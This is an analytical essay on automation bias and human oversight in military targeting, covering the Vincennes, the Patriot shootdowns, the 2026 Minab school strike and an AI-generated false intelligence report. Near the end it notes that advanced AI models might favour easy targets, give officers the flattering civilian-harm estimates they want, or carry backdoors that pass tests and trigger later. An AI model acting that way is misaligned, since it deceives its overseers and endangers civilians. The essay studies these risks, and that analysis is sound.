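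An identification supervisor was also reading transponder replies on a separate indicator. The supervisor selected the airliner as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol moved with the aircraft, but the indicator kept picking up replies from the area around the airport, because an operator had to move its coverage by hand. It showed Mode II code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Radio signals travelled unusually far in that day's weather, and Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could have answered the ship's query.

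Nobody can confirm which aircraft sent that reply, but the explanation fits the equipment and the tapes. It also makes the mistake understandable, because an operator who selects a track and then sees a code will naturally assume the code came from that track. The interface needed to show where the indicator was picking up signals, or move the setting automatically, as Fogarty later recommended.

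A colleague queried the aircraft again and got only a Mode III reply. By then the supervisor had announced over the internal circuit that it was an F-14, and another operator soon added that label to its symbol on the large screen. One officer told the captain that the aircraft was a "possible COMAIR", or commercial aircraft. The captain acknowledged the remark, but the F-14 label remained on the screen.

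The crew had reasons to expect a fighter. Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence had warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend. Iranian jets had flown during a sea battle in April, and an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS *Stark* the year before. Over the previous month, American ships in the Gulf had made 150 radio challenges to aircraft, only two of them to airliners. Headquarters had ordered ships to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy" until they had grounds to change it.

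The airline schedule might have corrected the mistake. According to *The Fog of War*, an official Navy history (Cox, 2018), a sailor checked the schedule but did not find the flight, partly because the room was dark, the airport was in a different time zone and the aircraft was late.

Training made matters worse. In an exercise two months earlier, the crew had picked out 17 attacking aircraft from other traffic, but mainly by using an encrypted transponder mode that airliners don't carry. The exercise taught the crew to identify friendly aircraft but gave them much less practice at recognising neutral ones. An officer quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident* similarly criticised the Navy for preparing its sailors for a war with the Soviet Union rather than for a Gulf full of civilian traffic.

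Aegis officers later told researchers that they mostly identified contacts by matching features. The crew of the *Vincennes* had four features that fitted an attacker: takeoff from a military airfield, a closing course, no answer to warnings and a fighter's identification code. The code was false, and the other three were accurate but fitted an airliner just as well.

### The altitude on the small screen

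The ship's radar measured the aircraft's altitude correctly throughout. Four large displays showed the commanders each track's position, course and speed, but could not show altitude as it changed. To find the altitude, an operator had to select the aircraft and read a number on a small screen at the console. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, the operator had to remember one number and compare it with the next.

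Other crew members were reading those numbers aloud in the *Vincennes*'s repeated radio warnings to the aircraft. The warnings gave its altitude as 4,000 feet at 9:49, 7,000 at 9:51, and then 9,000 and 10,000 at 9:52. Each warning was correct, but nobody seems to have put them together as evidence that the aircraft was climbing.

In the last half minute before the captain decided to fire, the tactical information coordinator, who helped track nearby aircraft, began reporting that the aircraft was descending. The coordinator worried that others were forgetting the aircraft during the gunfight and used every gap on the internal circuit to update them. The coordinator was reportedly yelling by the end, according to General George Crist, who reviewed the report as head of US Central Command.

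These reports went to the captain's chief adviser on air defence, who could have checked them on his console. "I had no reason to doubt them," he told the investigators. The captain considered this officer his best in air warfare and had moved him to a seat beside his own. The move left the post that normally coordinated air defence to a less experienced officer who had not completed the formal qualification. It also gave the adviser the job of talking to headquarters by radio. Fogarty thought this arrangement weakened the independent check on the aircraft's identity and flight path.

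Investigators never fully established why the coordinator reported a descent. The coordinator may have read out falling distances that others took for altitudes. The U.S. Department of Defense's medical advisers suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously alter information to fit what they expect. The term describes the error well, but as an explanation it risks being circular, as Flach found with "loss of situation awareness", because the main evidence that expectations distorted the coordinator's perception is the error itself.

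Memory is a further problem. The internal circuit is not on the investigators' list of recorded circuits, so much of what people said on it is known only from testimony. One controller remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet and 6 miles. Fogarty found that the airliner was at about that height 33 seconds after the missiles hit it, as it fell. The pilots in Mosier's experiment made a similar mistake when they remembered signs of a fire that had never appeared.

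### A disputed track number

Cox gives another explanation. The *Vincennes* first called the airliner track 4474. The frigate USS *Sides* reported the same aircraft as 4131, and the linked computers kept 4131. Track 4474 soon came to refer to an American jet over the Gulf of Oman. In Cox's account, when the captain asked about 4474, the crew correctly answered that it was descending at 450 knots, but they were describing the American jet, not the airliner.

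Fogarty found that no mix-up of this kind had occurred, because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. That finding doesn't rule out an operator using the old number, 4474. The tapes show that somebody selected it for five seconds at 9:52, when the jet was flying at 448 knots, very close to the speed some of the crew remembered for the airliner.

But the same entry lists the jet at 11,900 feet, and the track number left the system 40 seconds later, probably before the coordinator first reported a descent. Confusion between tracks could therefore explain the wrong speed and may have helped start the belief in a dive, but it poorly explains the repeated reports that followed.

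### Did Aegis identify the airliner?

Some recent writing overstates how well Aegis performed. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a comparison of Aegis and Patriot from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) say that Aegis identified the aircraft as a civilian one climbing after take-off. The investigation supports the claim that Aegis identified the aircraft as climbing, but not that it identified it as civilian.

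Aegis measured a climb and recorded a Mode III code. Neither identifies an airliner, because fighters also climb and Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III, sometimes while following civilian air routes. The one automatic identification rule legible in the declassified report applied to objects flying at 1,150 knots or more, three times the airliner's speed. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis "was never advertised" as able to identify types of aircraft. The crew supplied the only label for the type of aircraft, "F-14".

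The Vincennes crew missed subtle evidence. To recognize the airliner, somebody had to notice that its altitude reading was rising, remember that the only confirmed code was one that airliners use, and seriously consider that it might be an airliner. The computer never announced "civilian airliner," so the case is not an example of a crew rejecting a machine's advice.

Senior officers also disagreed about whether the false report that the aircraft was descending determined the decision to fire. Crist thought it may have been pivotal. Fogarty wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the system. Crowe doubted that correct information would have changed the outcome, because an unidentified aircraft would still have been approaching without answering during a battle.

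As Crowe argued, correcting the altitude might not have been enough, but his argument assumes that an unidentified aircraft should be treated as hostile. Rogers had already held fire at 20 miles against what he believed was an F-14, so he was still open to evidence. A firm report that the aircraft was climbing through 12,000 feet in an airline corridor might have delayed his decision by a few seconds, though it is impossible to know from the tapes how he would have used them.

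### Where awareness failed on the Vincennes

In Endsley's terms, the failure began with perception. The altitude was available but hard to take in, and the coordinator apparently misread or misreported it. The transponder error was also one of perception, since the supervisor attached a real code to the wrong aircraft. These errors contributed to a wrong understanding, that an F-14 was attacking, and a wrong projection, that it would soon be able to strike.

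The captain's awareness failed differently. His display was set to follow the gunboats, and he relied on officers he trusted to tell him about the aircraft. Stanton's method is useful here because it traces how a fact passes between people, and so can show how the accurate altitude failed to reach him. Asking only what he knew would miss this.

The clearest case of deference to Aegis that morning was on the USS *Sides*, a frigate about 18 miles away that didn't have the system. Its crew saw the aircraft climbing, and two of them recalled judging that it was a civilian flight. The frigate's captain, Commander David Carlson, concluded that it was not a threat. Cox says that Carlson took it for an airliner but kept this to himself because he assumed that the *Vincennes*, with its superior radar, had a better picture.

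The main error on the *Vincennes* was that the crew trusted a spoken report over accurate measurements. Automation bias doesn't describe this error, since the crew neither followed a wrong recommendation nor missed a problem because an alarm failed to sound. The Mode II code comes closer, because operators accepted one electronic cue that the main system did not confirm. Even there, the indicator had probably detected a real signal, and the mistake came from a design that hid the signal's source and from the crew's expectations.

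### Three Patriot incidents

Patriot is the US Army's best-known ground-based air-defence system and works much like the battery in the opening example. In March and April 2003 it was involved in three friendly-fire incidents.

On 23 March a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew queried the aircraft's transponder and got no reply. They believed a missile was coming for them, so they fired, killing both airmen.

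The British board of inquiry found faults with the Patriot software, the Tornado and the battery. The software's criteria for such missiles were very broad, because they covered types from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed without warning its crew. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew had limited information about other air traffic. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The board thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

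In the second incident, a Patriot radar mistakenly tracked an American F-16. The pilot took it for an enemy air-defence radar and fired at it, damaging it but injuring nobody. The battery had failed to recognise a friendly aircraft, and the pilot's warning equipment could show that a radar was tracking him but not that it belonged to his own side.

On 2 April a Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had shown a ballistic missile where there was only the aircraft. According to *Army of None* (2018), by the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre, the battery was in automatic mode but couldn't fire because its launchers were on standby. An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready in case the crew needed them. Once they were ready, the battery fired by itself. In Scharre's account, the officer's deliberate order allowed the launch,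 but the officer thought of it as preparation.

### Nine missiles and thousands of aircraft

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. According to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, the board still called the system a "substantial success" because the batteries appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles.

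That number also helps explain the mistakes. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main campaign. At a hypothetical error rate of one sortie in 10,000, the system would have classified about four aircraft as missiles. Since there were nine real missiles, nearly a third of all missile warnings would have been wrong. This is the same problem as with the ten hostile tracks in a thousand.

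According to SpaceNews, the board found that systems for telling friend from enemy had performed poorly, that the Army couldn't combine Patriot's data with data from other sensors, and that the batteries had too much autonomy. The poor identification was "not exactly a surprise", according to a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

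Tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but its reputation after the 1991 Gulf War made the problem easy to overlook. It is hard to blame a young officer for the effects of a known fault that nobody repaired. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since its early years, studied the incidents for the Army. He argued that the Army had automated the crews' work without considering what would be left for them to do, and then trained them through drills that rewarded speed. Parasuraman and Riley would call this abuse of automation.

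Hawley later concluded that a system that requires human approval is in effect fully automatic when its crew is inadequately trained. The Tornado case supports him, because a person decided to fire but had little basis for questioning the computer's classification.

### Does automation bias explain the Patriot cases?

Jovchevski and colleagues cite the Patriot shoot-downs as an example of automation bias in war. They write that operators followed the system's threat classification even though they had noticed that some displays were wrong. On the surface this looks like a textbook commission error, because the operators acted on the system's incorrect classification of a target as a missile.

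Their own definition requires that contrary evidence be available to the operator, which makes the Tornado case less clear. The Tornado gave no transponder reply, and the battery had no direct link to a wider air picture, so the best evidence that the track was friendly was outside the shelter.

The crew may have had some contrary evidence. Patriot lets operators judge a track by its location and speed, and an experienced crew might have noticed that this one was moving like an aircraft on its way home. But the crew had about a minute, believed that they were the target, and had trained on generic threats rather than false alarms. Automation bias may describe part of what they did, but treating it as the main explanation puts too much weight on the last people who could have prevented the shoot-down and too little on the software, the missing communications link and the training.

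Too much trust in the computer's labels explains the F/A-18 case even less well. If Scharre's account is right, the crew changed the state of the launchers without realising what the automatic mode would do next, rather than approving a recommendation to fire. Human factors researchers call this mode confusion, and warning operators to doubt the labels would not have prevented it.

In Endsley's terms, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado perceived what their screens showed but failed mainly at comprehension, because they treated a provisional classification as fact. Missing data, including the transponder reply and other units' tracks, led to this mistake. The F/A-18 case also involved a failure of projection, since nobody foresaw that making the launchers ready would launch a missile.

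### What the two services chose

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita use Aegis and Patriot to show how organisations influence people's reliance on machines. The two systems have similar capabilities. In each, people can identify tracks themselves or let the computer do it, and the crew can be in the loop or on the loop when the system fires.

The Army and Navy used these options differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, because crews have so little time to respond to ballistic missiles. The Navy assigned several sailors to identify each track, even when Aegis was in an automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army relied more on automation and the Navy more on people, and that either approach can fail.

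The contrast is useful, but it can't show that these policies caused the shoot-downs. The two systems faced different threats fifteen years apart, and a few accidents are little evidence of how often either approach works. Some of the Navy evidence also comes from a training manual published in 1991, three years after the *Vincennes* fired. Under the manual's rule, crews assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and the contact gives no correct transponder reply. That rule is as crude as any in the software, even though the Navy left the decision to people.

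The default mode also only partly explains the Army's Patriot incidents. In at least one of them, a person had to confirm the engagement and did. Switching every battery from automatic to semi-automatic would have prevented some launches, but it would not have helped the crew that fired on the Tornado identify the aircraft.

### Remedies that pull in opposite directions

After the Patriot incidents, the Defense Science Board wanted operators to have a larger role in choosing targets. That was sensible for batteries whose software had too much autonomy. The crew of the *Vincennes* already had that role. They chose the target, argued about it briefly and could not launch until the captain turned a key.

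The opposite advice, to rely more on the system's data, might have saved Flight 655. Given to a Patriot crew without qualification, it would have reinforced the habit that led to the deaths of the Tornado's crew. The difference is whether the crew was trusting the machine to measure something or to interpret it. Radar measures altitude directly and usually well. The system infers a label such as "anti-radiation missile" from several measurements and a set of rules, and the rules may be wrong for a particular war. Crews need to know whether they are looking at a measurement or an inference.

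Crowe suggested showing on the large screen whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, which would have had different effects in the two cases. An upward arrow beside Flight 655 would have shown everyone that the aircraft was climbing, contrary to the coordinator's reports. For the Tornado, an accurate downward arrow might have made the Patriot crew more confident in their mistaken classification, because a landing aircraft and an attacking missile both descend. The crew needed a reason to doubt the classification, such as a friendly track from another radar.

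Waiting to fire helps only if better information reaches the person who decides before the wait ends. The British board thought that a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado. Rogers held fire as the aircraft approaching the Vincennes closed from 20 miles to less than 12, but during that time he received false reports that it was diving.

The Navy responded to the *Vincennes* with a long research programme on decisions under stress, but in December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, the USS *Gettysburg*, mistakenly shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea as it was returning to its aircraft carrier. The ships had been defending themselves against missiles and drones from Yemen. Both aviators ejected and survived. The Navy's investigation, released a year later, found that the crew had mistaken the jet for an anti-ship missile, and that problems with identification and data-sharing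 equipment had contributed. Those findings resemble the Patriot cases, but the investigation also found that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available to him, which is closer to the *Vincennes*. Repairing the equipment would have addressed only part of the problem, because the crew also had to use the information still available from the equipment that worked.

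## The Minab school strike and AI-assisted targeting in 2026

The crews of the *Vincennes* and the Patriot batteries had minutes to judge something flying towards them. Staff who plan strikes on buildings usually have longer, and their targets don't move. Even so, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The US military's records still listed the building as part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

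Planners had prepared that day's strikes using the Maven Smart System, a decision support system. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so most of what is known about Maven's role comes from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously.

### What Maven does

Project Maven began in 2017 because American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. The software company Palantir builds the present system, which had more than 20,000 users by May 2025, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

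Maven first puts many kinds of data on one map. In 2024 the version at Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Such systems can combine drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said people used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

Computer-vision models then search the images for possible targets. When a model finds one, a labeled yellow box appears around it on the user's screen, and a human analyst is supposed to confirm or correct the label.

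In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user next clicks on a target and sees which aircraft or other weapons could strike it. An algorithm can propose and rank the options, and the user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. After choosing one, the user can order the strike and watch the result in the same program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that this work used to take eight or nine systems, and people moved detections between them by hand.

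Maven can also draw up the list of targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes commanders asking Maven for targets of a certain kind, such as missile batteries, and having it rank them by importance. After a strike, it can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

Part of this depends on Anthropic's Claude, a large language model that summarises documents and answers questions in ordinary English. Accounts of its role differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The second account is more specific, but an officer looking at a list of "points of interest" might not notice how it differs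 from a list of suggested targets.

In the four-stage model of automation, Maven does most of the information gathering and much of the analysis, and it suggests actions. It now also has a role in the last stage, since the order to strike goes out from the same screen. Copying detections from one system to another was slow, dull work, but each handover gave someone a chance to ask what the building was.

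The gain in speed is large. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor", but gives no figure for how often the resulting targets were correct.

Pentagon figures published in 2024 and quoted by Air Force Times showed that Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. The software has probably improved a good deal since then. These figures have little bearing on Minab, because the mistake there was in a database years before Maven used it. Nobody has reported that a vision model mistook the school for a naval building.

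### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building had once belonged to the base next door. Satellite images from 2013 show roads linking the two, but by September 2016 the building was partitioned off, according to a New York Times analysis carried by TribLive.

Bloomberg published the most detailed account of what followed, in September 2026, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter, relays its findings, and The Decoder summarises an earlier investigation by the Los Angeles Times. Together they give this sequence:

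| Date | At the site | In American records |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The building is part of the base | Military site |
| By 2017 | Walls and separate entrances cut it off from the base | No change |
| 2018 | Satellite images show painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings | No change |
| 2019 | The building is a school | An analyst records the changes, but in a tool with no link to the target database |
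| February 2026 | The building is a school | Still a military site |

One person in American intelligence noticed the change seven years before the strike, but their note never reached the database that commanders use to develop targets. That database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Other analysts reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry.

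Iran's navy had also been a low priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which focused more on Iranian missiles, China and North Korea. The agency passed the site to Central Command with a "target coding" that labelled the school building as military, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026). Officers there then used the agency's outdated data to create the coordinates for the missiles.

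This case is better understood by tracing information through the whole system, as Stanton and colleagues do, than by asking what any one officer knew. An analyst had noted the school in 2019, but the note did not pass from one database to another. In Endsley's terms, the officers who set the coordinates had a perception problem, because the note was not available to them. However, anyone who looked at a recent image could have seen the walls and the playground, and Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, adds that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

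American procedure includes an optional step, target vetting, in which staff check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it vetted them. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

### A thousand targets in a day

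The order for an extensive assault came in the last days of February, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to CSIS, that was ten times as many as was possible before Maven. Bloomberg's sources said that work on proposed target lists, which had taken staff hours in earlier wars, took minutes with Maven.

Striking faster can do harm even if each target is no more likely to be wrong. Suppose one record in 200 is badly out of date. A headquarters that strikes 100 targets a day will hit a wrong building about every second day, and may learn from the first mistake before repeating it. At 1,000 targets a day, it will hit about five wrong buildings before anyone has looked at the damage.

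The Pentagon had also removed people whose job was to catch such mistakes. On orders from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, it had cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people across the department. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

We can't know whether a team of ten would have caught the error, since earlier reviewers had missed it. But a specialist in civilian harm would have been looking for schools, while a targeting officer was looking for the navy. Adding a reviewer with a different goal is therefore more useful than adding another with the same goal.

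### Was it an omission error?

Erfan also relays Bloomberg's claim that some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, and that it didn't.

If that is true, missing the old record fits an omission error. According to The Decoder, the imagery was seven years old, and the staff didn't need special software to know that a building can change in that time. If they let the record through because they assumed Maven would have flagged it, they made the same kind of error as the students in the 1999 flying experiment.

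The students had more reason to rely on their aid's silence, because it usually meant that nothing had happened. When a machine isn't checking for a problem, its silence is not evidence that the problem is absent. After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions for re-examining the intelligence behind a target, which suggests that the earlier version lacked them or had something much weaker. The staff may therefore have relied on a check that did not exist. That mistake would fit Lee and See's account of trust, since the staff had seen how fast Maven worked but would have misunderstood what it did.

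However, the claim concerns only "some" personnel, and nobody has reported whether they handled the school. Jovchevski and colleagues would also ask whether contrary evidence was accessible and whether the workload was reasonable. A recent satellite image was presumably available, but an officer with a few minutes for a whole list may not have had time to open it, in which case much of the blame shifts to whoever set the pace.

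By contrast, PressTV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) relays a CNN story that senior commanders bypassed database warnings about outdated intelligence on targets in Iran. PressTV is an Iranian state broadcaster and has a motive to stress American recklessness, but the story was CNN's. If the CNN story is right, the database flagged the problem, and the commanders who dismissed the warnings did not make an omission error. The two reports could both be true if the warnings appeared in the database but the staff working in Maven never saw them.

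The strike may also have involved a commission error. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site for the first day and that some staff trusted its recommendations too much. An officer could have made both kinds of error in a single approval, by accepting the recommendation and failing to notice the old record.

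Checking Maven's recommendation against the official database would not have revealed the error, because the recommendation was based on that database's listing of the site as military. An officer who saw the two agree might have felt reassured, even though both relied on the same information.

### People, data or software

Albergotti's sources, who were former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, blamed humans. They argued that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. The Minab base was a deliberate target, one that planners select in advance, and had probably been on a list that people compiled over decades. Analysts missed the changes in the satellite images and either overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti thinks AI would be unlikely to make this error, because software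 can search far more material than people can.

Much of this describes how targets of this type are normally handled, and the sources had to infer what happened to this one. The last point also concerns a system the military could have had, one that searched the web for every building on the list. Such a system might well have found the school, but Maven, as Central Command used it, passed on the old label.

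Other early reports also blamed people. According to Klare, officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they called "human error in wartime". The Washington Post (2026) reported that an intelligence error on the target list was the probable cause. Bloomberg's account, published six months later, relies on people involved in the internal review, so it deserves more weight on what happened inside Central Command. However, those people may have had their own reasons to emphasise the software or the staff cuts, and outsiders cannot check their statements against the report.

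Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It is fair for Palantir to disclaim responsibility for the data, since the Defense Intelligence Agency oversees the database and a software company can't be expected to know which buildings in Minab are schools. But its disclaimer about identifying deficiencies supports the omission-error reading. If Maven was never meant to find weak intelligence, the staff who expected it to do so were badly mistaken about their main tool, and either Palantir or the Pentagon should have told them.

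Erfan and Albergotti differ more in their headlines than in their evidence. Erfan's headline says the Pentagon blames AI, though the article lists outdated intelligence and staff cuts alongside overreliance on AI. Albergotti's headline says humans were to blame, not AI. Both report that people left a false entry in the database long before Maven was involved. It is unclear whether a slower process without Maven would have caught the error. Earlier reviewers had more time and missed it, which is a reason not to put most of the blame on the software. But those reviewers were maintaining a list, and a planner about to fire missiles at a particular building has a much stronger reason to check again.

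Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but he did not say what that person knew. No account disputes that a person made the decision, and Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

### The dead and the unpublished inquiry

A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 people killed, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 156 dead, including 120 children. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reported in March that at least 165 civilians had died, and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gives at least 175 deaths. UNICEF reported that 168 students had died, according to L'Orient Today. Iranian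 state media gave 168 children and 14 adults, according to a CNN story carried by KEYT. The UN mission's figure is probably the best because the mission investigated the strike, but a separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died.

The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March, after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault. The investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April. An official told CNN that the subsequent delay was due to the need to examine failures going back years. On 19 May the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end", and in July members of Congress demanded the results. Bloomberg reported on 15 October that senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections. According to O'Connor, the Pentagon had still not released it on 26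 November.

The delay matters for research as well as for the victims' families. The Navy published much of its *Vincennes* investigation within months, and outsiders could compare what the crew remembered with what the ship's computers had recorded. Maven may hold similar records of which screens an officer opened, and for how long, before approving the school as a target. Those records would be better evidence than further interviews of whether anyone relied on the absence of a warning from Maven.

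### The Chinese ship

At Minab, people supplied the false label and the software repeated it. In a second case from the same war, the software itself seems to have produced the false information.

In spring 2026, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four people familiar with it. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship. The other two said military aircraft were already in the air, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. Officials stopped the operation after finding that the report was wrong.

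*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command questioned an AI chatbot using intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which went out to others in the military.

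The second step may have done as much harm as the first. Officers trust a standard report partly because they take its format as a sign that a trained person has weighed the sources. Here the software also applied the format, so a chatbot's guess looked like ordinary intelligence. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution, a former Air Force intelligence officer, said that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from (Keating, 2026, *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*). She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see what it is based on.

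Keating thinks the incident looks like a textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, who apparently had intelligence about the manifest and could have checked the chatbot's answer against it. But CNN's account doesn't establish whether that intelligence was clear enough to contradict the chatbot, or whether the analyst looked at it. Automation bias is a weaker explanation for the officers who received the report, because they trusted a document in a familiar format and may not have known that a machine had any part in it.

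CNN could not find out what the ship was actually carrying. The published accounts don't identify the chatbot or include the analyst's questions, and neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered CNN's requests for comment. One source said that the episode "almost started a war", but a boarding party that found no nuclear components might have caused only a diplomatic crisis.

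The accounts also differ on how the error came to light. In Schuler's version, officials discovered the chatbot's mistake when they looked more closely at the underlying intelligence. According to the Jerusalem Post, a special operations analyst discovered that AI had generated the report, though the newspaper may have confused this person with the analyst who wrote it. If a routine review caught the error, the military has a working safeguard, although it worked very late. If someone happened to ask where the claim came from, other false reports may have gone unnoticed. CNN found that the military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying information produced with AI.

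## Does human approval keep a human in control?

Every published account of Minab agrees that a person made the final decision. Officials often point to that step when asked whether software is choosing the targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said during the Iran war that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", as quoted in Newswav's *Congress calls for oversight following reports US military is using AI*. Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, said he was confident that a human was in the loop during strikes, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*.

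The argument behind these statements is that if no strike can go ahead without a person's approval, that person controls the strikes. It works only if several things are true of whoever gives the approval:

1. They have the information the decision requires, including some that the machine lacks.
2. They understand that information, and they know where the machine tends to go wrong.
3. They have time to use it.
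4. They are willing to refuse, and their superiors allow them to.
5. A refusal stops the strike.

If any of these five conditions is missing, the approval may be a formality. If each held for 90% of approvals, independently of the others, all five would hold for only 59%. In practice the failures probably cluster, because an officer who has no time also goes without information. Clustering would raise the figure, but to no more than 90%.

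### Information the machine lacks

A reviewer who relies on the same database as the software can catch only some of the software's errors. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 targets. Five of them rest on outdated records, and in another ten the software has confused two entries. A reviewer who checks each proposal against the database might notice eight of the ten mix-ups, because the proposal and the record disagree. The reviewer will miss all five errors caused by outdated records, because those proposals match the database. A second reviewer using the same database may find the last two mix-ups but will also miss those five.

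A reviewer with last week's satellite pictures might find four of those five, which are errors of the kind made at Minab.

People can also contribute knowledge beyond intelligence about the target. In British targeting, according to *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026), a legal adviser considers whether a strike would comply with international law, and a policy adviser considers whether it is a good idea. A lawful strike can still split a coalition or anger a country whose support a peace settlement will need. A score for military importance doesn't account for these political effects, so a person has something to add even if the software makes no mistakes about buildings.

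But software also influences which choices a person considers. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe an analyst who asks for ways to strike a target that is about to move. The analyst limits the search to weapons already in the area, and the system proposes one with a larger blast radius and gives a new estimate of civilian harm. The commander and a military lawyer then weigh that harm against the chance that the target escapes. They are making a real decision, but the system calculated the estimate they are using, and they may never see the options it left out.

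### Knowing where the machine goes wrong

Matviyuk, a Ukrainian quoted in Air Force Times, has repeatedly had to decide how much AI to use in his own semi-autonomous weapons. He said automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are all camouflaged. An operator who knows this can better judge when to distrust the software and why.

The newest systems may fail in ways that are harder for operators to learn. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list several failures that researchers have seen in experiments with advanced AI models and that could plausibly occur in military use. A model might favour unimportant targets because they are easy to confirm, or give officers the low estimate of civilian harm that they want to hear. An enemy might also tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests and misbehaves only in response to a particular trigger.

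A training course can warn officers about all of these problems. It would help most with the low estimates, which officers could compare with what happened after earlier strikes. It would help much less with tampering, because a model that has performed well in every test gives them no reason to suspect it. Armies have to check for tampering before the software reaches a headquarters.

### Eighty-six seconds

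According to Klare, officers supposedly reviewed every target in Iran before anyone ordered a strike. One person reviewing the first day's 1,000 targets for 24 hours without a break would have had 86 seconds for each. Ten teams working in parallel would have had about 14 minutes for each.

An opinion piece in the Fort Worth Star-Telegram puts the staff at roughly 20. On twelve-hour shifts, with ten people working at any time, that also gives 14 minutes. But the figure may come from the earlier Maven exercises, which involved 20 people.

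Fourteen minutes is enough to look at a recent photograph, but not to go through three weeks of video. If a proper check takes half an hour, 1,000 targets a day need 500 hours of work, or about 42 people on twelve-hour shifts. That is a small staff by the standards of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A shortage of review time is therefore partly the result of staffing decisions, and a commander can also reduce it by striking fewer targets.

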